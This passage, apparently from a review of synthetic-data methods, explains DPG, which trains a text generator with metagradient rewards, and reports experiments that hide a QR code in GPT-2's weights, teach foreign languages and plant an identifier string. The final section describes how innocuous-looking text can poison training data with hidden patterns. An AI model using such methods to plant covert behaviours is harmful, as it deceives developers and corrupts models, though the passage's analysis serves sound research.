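The direct approach is to generate a dataset, train the target model on it, measure $\Phi$ and give every text that number as its reward. With 98,304 texts, as in one of the experiments, the number gives almost no information about which texts helped. Training the generator this way would take a huge number of complete training runs of the target model.

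DPG trains the target model on the dataset with every weight equal to 1. It then computes the metagradient, which gives the slope $\tau_i = \partial\Phi/\partial w_i$ for each text, and uses $\tau_i$ as that text's reward. After GRPO has updated the generator, DPG resets the target model to its starting point and begins the next round. The weights never change during training and are used only to measure what each text contributes.

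To see why this works, suppose that a small change to the generator makes one text 1% more probable. The developer could draw new datasets in which it appears 1% more often on average, or keep the current dataset and give the text a weight of 1.01. The expected training loss is the same either way. For any small change from the current generator $\theta_0$, the matching weight is an importance weight,

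$$w_i(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(x_i)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(x_i)}.$$

At $\theta_0$ every weight is 1, and the derivative of $w_i$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_i)$. The chain rule then gives

$$\nabla_\theta F \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i \tau_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_i)\Big],$$

which is the standard update for reinforcement learning with $\tau_i$ as the reward for text $i$.

The result is approximate because weighting and repetition produce different amounts of noise. If a text's gradient is $g$, drawing it twice as often doubles its contribution to the average squared gradient, from $g^2$ to $2g^2$. Giving it a weight of 2 raises the contribution to $4g^2$. For SGD with learning rate $\eta$, batch size $B$ and $T$ steps, the paper proves that the error in the generator's gradient is of order

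$$\eta^{1/4}B^{-1/2} + \sqrt{\eta T}.$$

The approximation is therefore good when batches are large and the target model doesn't change much. The proof also assumes a convex loss, which language models don't have, so the experiments are more important evidence that the method works.

### A picture in the weights and a new language

In every experiment, the generator was a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model prompted to rephrase Wikipedia articles, with no mention of the real goal.

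The first goal was to draw a QR code in the parameters of GPT-2. The researchers took a 21 by 21 patch of GPT-2's output matrix and coloured each entry according to whether training had raised or lowered it. After 200 updates to the generator, training GPT-2 on the generator's text for 96 ordinary steps produced a pattern that a phone could scan. They ran this experiment only once, without a separate test on unseen articles.

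A smaller picture, the number 67 in a patch of 6 by 7 entries, allowed more comparisons. On unseen articles, the only perfect picture came from a generator whose rewards used Adam and all 96 training steps. The first attempt came close, and a second with different articles succeeded. Rewards from one or eight steps did somewhat worse. When the goal was to shrink the entries of the output matrix, one-step rewards stopped helping early. These results support using more training steps to compute rewards, but the number of steps was only weakly related to performance.

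The next goal was a low loss on stories in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The generator learned to write in the right language each time, although the articles and the prompt were in English. In the Spanish run, it seems to have switched from encyclopedia articles to stories before it switched to Spanish. The table shows the Llama model's perplexity on new stories (lower is better). The researchers trained the model on 10 million tokens from each generator or, for the last row, on about 2,300 real stories.

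| Training text | German | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 133.9 | 204.3 | 89.2 | 129.3 |
| Untuned generator | 141.0 | 218.4 | 97.3 | 145.0 |
| Generator rewarded by a language classifier | 127.7 | 368.0 | 91.2 | 211.2 |
| DPG with SGD | 98.7 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 86.9 |
| DPG with Adam | 64.0 | 31.1 | 33.1 | 43.1 |
| Real stories | 43.8 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 29.9 |

A generator can exploit a reward like the language classifier. The Spanish generator trained with that reward ended up repeating "en el año" ("in the year"), which the classifier classified as Spanish but which made the target model worse. DPG avoided this because its reward depended on what the target model learned from the text. But training directly on the real stories worked better than DPG, so a generator is not always the best use of trusted examples.

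The last goal was a low loss on one identifier, a random string of 32 letters and digits. The generator gradually learned to write the string from the rewards alone, although it appeared nowhere in the prompts or the generator's early output. This makes the flaw in OptimSyn's MedQA test more worrying. If a developer computes rewards from exam questions, the generator could in principle learn to put their answers into the training data without ever seeing the exam.

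The generator needed rewards computed with Adam to draw the pictures, write in the right language and produce the identifier. With SGD and a single training step, the metagradient is TracIn's gradient product, which ignores Adam's scaling of each update. The table shows that SGD rewards still helped lower perplexity, so the paper's conclusion that Adam is critical doesn't hold for every goal.

### Computation compared with weighting

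Weighting requires a score for each example in the training set. Training a generator also requires producing and scoring many texts used only for that training. For the QR code, the generator wrote almost 20 million texts over 200 rounds, while the final training run used fewer than 100,000. Each round required a full metagradient calculation. Limited computing power restricted the Llama experiments to one training step per reward, and no target model had more than about a billion parameters.

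OptimSyn's first-order scores need much less computation. Processing about 20,000 samples took ten hours on eight H200 GPUs, or 80 GPU-hours. At the speed reported for EOGP, one B200 GPU could score 20,000 existing examples for a 7-billion-parameter model in about half an hour.

Yu and Xiong give the most direct comparison. For their 400-million-parameter model, one pass over the real text took 2.7 GPU-hours of training. Selecting text by influence added 0.3 GPU-hours, and generating new text added 10.9. Because the model trained on each text several times, generation made up only 27% of the run's total computation. For a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the share fell to 19% because the generator stayed the same size.

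Using one generator for several models further spreads out the computation needed to tune it. Li and colleagues tuned a generator for a 1.1-billion-parameter model, and the data it produced also improved four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Learned weights can also transfer to larger models, but new text can be weighted only if the method learned a rule for assigning weights.

### Effects that a reader can't see

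When the goal was to shrink GPT-2's output matrix, the generator's text turned into obvious gibberish. But the texts that drew the number 67 still looked like ordinary rephrasings, such as a profile of a German rally co-driver. The SGD generator's text is also hard to interpret. It made models much better at predicting Spanish stories, even though the text wasn't in Spanish.

The DPG paper warns that attackers could use the method to poison training data with subtle biases or behaviours. Honest developers face a similar problem, because a generator may raise its reward through an effect that nobody intended. Source checks like SynPro's can catch invented facts, but a faithful rephrasing could still carry a hidden pattern in its wording. Developers therefore have to test the trained model as well as read the data, and the tests have to cover behaviours that the reward didn't measure.
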